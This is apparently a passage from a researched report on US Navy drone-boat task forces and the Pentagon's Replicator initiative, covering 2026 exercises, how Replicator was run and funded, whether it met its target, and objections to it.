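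He was open about having to prove the idea to his superiors. He wanted to show a return on the money, and that the group could keep working after losing boats and quickly replace them. He planned to collect data on each boat and its components so he could tell whether each mission had met its goal and, if not, which part had failed. A convincing test would also have a destroyer and a flotilla watch the same waters for several months, and count what each detected and missed. The Navy doesn't appear to have published such a test.

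These boats cannot do some of a destroyer's work. The Sixth Fleet's destroyers at Rota, in Spain, defend against ballistic missiles, a job that requires powerful radar and large interceptors. In the Red Sea, American forces had fired more than 200 missiles at Houthi missiles and drones by January 2025. Ukraine has shown that a small boat can shoot down an aircraft that is hunting it, but protecting other ships from a missile attack is much harder. A destroyer can also send sailors aboard a suspicious vessel to search it. Mattis himself presents the drones as a "hedge force" that would add to the regular fleet where it has too few ships.

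### Exercises in 2026

The task force's published work in 2026 has been mostly demonstrations. On 9 February, under its new commander, Rear Adm. Kelly Ward, it launched a Lightfish from a Seychelles vessel during Cutlass Express, an exercise in the Indian Ocean. Seapower (2026) reported that this was the unit's first launch of a Lightfish from a partner's vessel, and that the unit had 22 USVs, with more on the way. Mattis had given the same figure the previous September, when he expected 14 more within several months, so the fleet seems to have grown more slowly than he planned.

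At Obangame Express in Cameroon in April, operators ashore used Lightfish to find mock threat vessels, then sent GARCs to intercept them. U.S. 6th Fleet's *U.S., Cameroon Boost Maritime Security with Unmanned Systems During Obangame Express 2026* (2026) claims that such boats can reach contested waters "within hours" and need minimal infrastructure. That depends on having boats nearby and somewhere to launch them. Navy construction crews at the same exercise were building a floating pier for USVs. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *From Pier to Platform* (2026) says a goal of the wider effort is to make unmanned systems part of routine operations.

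The exercise in Norway from 4 to 24 May was more of an experiment. Crews were "testing the feasibility" of operating GARCs and Lightfish from Ramsund, in the Arctic, and whether the vessels could monitor hard-to-reach fjords, according to U.S. 6th Fleet's *U.S. Navy Launches High-Tech Unmanned Systems During Bilateral Exercise with Norway* (2026). The wider exercise covered defensive work such as clearing mines and protecting undersea infrastructure.

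In June the GARCs returned to BALTOPS as mock attackers, and rain and choppy seas made them hard to spot. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the Navy was putting prototypes into exercises and operations while "still sort of shaping requirements".

Task Force 66 came closest to a standing patrol like the Fourth Fleet's after BALTOPS in 2025, when it passed video and location data to NATO's Task Force X, which was monitoring the Baltic. Its help for Ukraine was probably its most substantial real-world work through 2025, but Mattis told Breaking Defense that details of what the United States had provided were classified.

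## Replicator and its debt to Task Force 59

Replicator, through which the Navy was buying Task Force 66's GARCs, had a public link to Task Force 59 almost from the start. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the initiative on 28 August 2023 and explained it in a second speech, "Unpacking the Replicator Initiative", on 6 September. There she cited Task Force 59's sail drones and Wave Gliders as examples of the kind of system the Pentagon would field, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program*. She also cited Northern Edge, an Alaskan exercise where forces had demonstrated autonomous technology.

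Hicks argued that Replicator didn't need a new programme office because the armed services were already developing such drones. Task Force 59 was good evidence for this, since it had started using commercial boats within months, with money the fleet already had. But she seems to have cited it as an example of the technology, not as a model for how to buy thousands of drones.

The press emphasized the link more. In *Pentagon Plans Vast AI Fleet to Counter China Threat*, Youssef and Gordon (2023) wrote that one approach could be to build on what Task Force 59 had demonstrated. They quote an interview Hicks gave the day before the speech, but they don't attribute this idea to her.

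One passage of the speech does fit Task Force 59 closely. Hicks asked her audience to imagine groups of floating drones "powered by the sun and other virtually-limitless resources" and packed with sensors, which describes Saildrones well. She also imagined ground robots carrying supplies, satellites launched scores at a time, and flocks of aircraft "building on what we've seen in Ukraine". The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) quotes all of this without mentioning Task Force 59.

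### The insiders' history

Hicks gave a much longer account in June 2026 in *Move Fast and Scale*, written with her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. The paper never names Task Force 59, either in the main text or in its 130 notes. Hicks and Sherman must have known about it, since both worked on the 2023 speeches.

They trace Replicator to the Pentagon's frequent failure to get its prototypes into mass production, one of several procurement gaps that officials call "valleys of death". In April 2022 Hicks had started the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, in which senior officials cleared obstacles for a few promising programmes. On average, it brought them into service two to four years sooner.

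In June 2023 her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, drew on that experience to propose that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on one "big bet", delivering a single kind of equipment quickly to show the rest of the department that it could be done. The two women first called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing".

Hicks chose drones only after settling on this approach. She had watched the Navy turn a planned attack drone for aircraft carriers into a tanker, and thought all the services had been slow to adopt uncrewed systems. Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in Asia and the Pacific, had also put drones of this kind at the top of its list of what it wanted DIU to accelerate. In her launch speech, quoted in Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* (2023), Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage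 in "mass", its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

Hicks and Sherman have a stake in how people remember Replicator, and they call their history abridged. Still, they credit many colleagues by name and describe several precedents, including the Pentagon's rush to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. It would be odd for them to leave out Task Force 59 if it had shaped the plan.

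Task Force 59 may have had some indirect influence on Replicator. At the first meeting of Replicator's steering group, in late September 2023, Central Command, Southern Command and others offered lists of systems that they had already validated in pilot projects. Central Command's pilots included Task Force 59, and Southern Command's Fourth Fleet had started its drone campaign two months earlier. But Hicks and Sherman don't say which systems were on the lists or whether the Pentagon bought any of them.

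Shanaberger also consulted Michael Stewart of the Unmanned Task Force, the forerunner of the Navy office that worked with Task Force 66. Replicator and Task Force 66 therefore shared a Navy source besides Task Force 59.

### How Replicator worked

Hicks ran Replicator with Adm. Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their steering group of the department's civilian and military leaders met every quarter. DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a working group that met about once a month. His staff looked for what was delaying each system and found the people who could fix it.

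DIU coordinated the work, but the armed services led the buying and the regional commands worked out how to use the drones. Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, explained why at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). She said DIU could have tried to do more of the work itself, but that wouldn't have changed how the rest of the department behaved.

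Much of Replicator's speed came from doing approvals in parallel. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the services confirm in turn that a system meets a recognised need, each sending a memo to the next office. For Replicator, they settled this together on a secure call. Hicks and Sherman write that identifying needs and choosing systems can take one to two years. Hicks approved Replicator's first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after announcing the initiative. She later said that some competitive contracts were awarded within three to four months of Congress providing the money, about a third of the usual time, according to Air University.

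The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years, less than 0.1% of the defence budget. For the first year, it looked for money in programmes that were behind schedule in spending theirs. It needed Congress's approval to move larger sums, and Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late. Legislators publicly acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, which Hicks and Sherman say was less than the real total.

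### Buying first and learning later

Task Force 59 tested a drone at sea before deciding whether to keep it, whereas Hicks announced a target number of drones and a deadline for Replicator before anyone had chosen the drones. She did this because a public promise made it harder for officials to delay or weaken the plan.

The deadline favoured drones that were nearly ready for mass production, such as the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Kumar recalled that Ukraine was already using Switchblades but the manufacturer was still making them in single digits. Replicator also backed newer designs, and Kumar acknowledged that some of these hadn't achieved everything they needed to within two years.

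With this approach, troops found many of the faults after delivery. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the drone-buying phase of Replicator at DIU, told the Brookings audience about a brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator supplied him with Switchblades and two types of small surveillance drone. In exercises, the commander found these were some of his most lethal systems, but his staff spent about an hour telling Allen's team what still needed fixing. Allen accepted that Replicator "probably didn't select the perfect systems".

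Task Force 59 could drop a disappointing boat when its short contract ran out, whereas a service that has bought hundreds of drones has to accept their faults or pay to fix them. Kumar said the intention was to improve later drones as they came off the production line. But small trials give a manufacturer little reason to expand its factory. Replicator's large orders could provide that reason, and Hicks wanted them to persuade companies and investors that the Pentagon was a dependable customer.

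Hicks approved a second group of systems in the summer of 2024. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) describes the group as a mix of air and sea systems and software. The software was meant to keep communications working under attack and to support "collaborative autonomy", in which drones of different types work together. Kumar said that thousands of drones were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them all. Task Force 59 had faced the same problem on a smaller scale when Corridan wanted one sailor to control 100 drones.

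Allen thought Replicator's most important effect would be at sea. The Navy had already wanted an uncrewed fleet, he said, but Replicator gave it a mandate to change how it bought one. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran open competitions for USVs and for software to let them swarm. Its *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2023) promised the first, a call for unmanned systems, for that December. Allen expected that by the late 2020s the Navy would probably have the world's largest USV fleet. In this respect, Replicator moved the Navy away from Task Force 59's contractor-owned model.

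### Did Replicator reach its target?

Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that the test was whether the Pentagon fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, according to the transcript published by Defense Writers Group (2023). That gave the Pentagon until August 2025.

The first drones reached troops in May 2024, and Hicks said in January 2025, shortly before she left office, that Replicator was on track. When Allen left around June 2025, the program had delivered "hundreds" of drones and had thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished", but most of the drones had not yet been delivered. To reach even 2,000 by the deadline, manufacturers would have had to deliver more than 1,000 in about two months, after delivering fewer than 1,000 in the previous year.

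The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a final count, and it most likely missed the deadline. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether it met the target on time, but that it may have since. They say one possible cause of delay is that wind and wildfires in Southern California disrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

In July 2025 Congress provided another $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator's work had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. The initiative continued, and in December Adm. Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said it was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in live exercises.

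Hicks had also wanted the Pentagon to repeat the process on other problems. It did so once before she left, in September 2024, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose defence against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2. The Trump administration moved that work to a new task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

### Objections to Replicator

Some manufacturers doubted that the money was enough. Kevin Decker, the chief executive of the drone maker Ocean Aero, told Youssef and Gordon that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy only "hundreds of the truly capable ocean drones" needed to deter China. Decker sells such drones, but his arithmetic was reasonable. If $1 billion had to pay for 4,000 systems, each could cost at most $250,000 on average, even if none of the money went to software. To reach 4,000, the Pentagon would have to buy mostly small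 drones and munitions, unless the services added a lot of their own money. The services did have to pay for most of the drones in the second group.

In Congress, Representative Mike Gallagher worried that the Pentagon would take the money for Replicator from long-range missiles. Hicks assured him it wouldn't, and said the drones would complement such weapons, not replace them.

The secrecy caused more trouble. Companies, reporters and members of Congress wanted to know what the Pentagon was buying, but Hicks would give the details only in classified briefings. She told reporters that Replicator was meant to "create dilemmas for China", which would be harder if China knew which systems to prepare for. She and Sherman now accept that giving the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Their case for secrecy is strong for the drones' designs and locations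 but weaker for the number delivered, because Hicks had made the target public and outsiders can't check whether it was met without that figure.

In written testimony for a House hearing in October 2023, Bryan Clark (2023) noted that officials had said little about Replicator beyond its aim of fielding thousands of systems to counter China's advantages. He wanted the Pentagon to use drones to make its forces more adaptable, not just more numerous. Under his approach, commanders would spread their forces out and combine sensors, weapons and electronic jammers in different ways, making it harder for China to understand what it was facing. The military couldn't afford to do this by adding crewed ships and aircraft, he argued, so it needed a larger share of uncrewed ones.

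Hicks and Sherman write that she never thought numbers alone would be enough. The second group of systems also partly provided what Clark wanted, since commanders can recombine drones more easily if their software works together.

Human rights groups object to autonomous weapons more generally and argue that militaries shouldn't use them in combat without a human operator. The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* reports Hicks's answer: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop." Pentagon guidelines also call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" before any use of force.

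This only partly answers the objection. A commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each target, just as an officer can be responsible for a minefield without choosing which ship sets off a mine. The guidelines leave room for disagreement about how much judgment is "appropriate". The question hardly arose with Task Force 59's surveillance, where people decided what to do about unusual ships. It matters much more for armed drones that coordinate with one another, especially if the enemy jams their links to human operators.

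### Central Command under Cooper

Brad Cooper, the admiral who founded Task Force 59, took charge of Central Command in August 2025. The next month, the command created a Rapid Employment Joint Task Force to get new technology to deployed forces faster. Joy Shanaberger, the command's chief technology officer, led it. She is almost certainly the adviser who proposed Replicator, since they share an unusual name and a field, though Hicks and Sherman don't mention the later job.

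By late November Central Command had a squadron of LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) drones in the region. These are one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets. In December the command announced Task Force Scorpion Strike to operate the squadron. Later that month Task Force 59 launched a LUCAS from a Navy ship, doing its usual job of finding out how the fleet could use a new system, but this time with a weapon.

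In August 2026, Central Command followed this with Task Force Falcon Strike, the multinational attack-drone unit. As with Task Force 59, Cooper gave the work to a separate unit and brought in partner countries.

Hicks and Sherman suggest that Replicator may prove to have been a turning point for military drones, citing a Wall Street Journal article about the success of LUCAS, an Iranian-inspired American drone, in the war with Iran. They don't say that Replicator paid for LUCAS. The clearest connection between Replicator and Cooper's new units is Shanaberger, who brought her Pentagon experience to the Middle East two years after Hicks cited Task Force 59 in her speech on Replicator.
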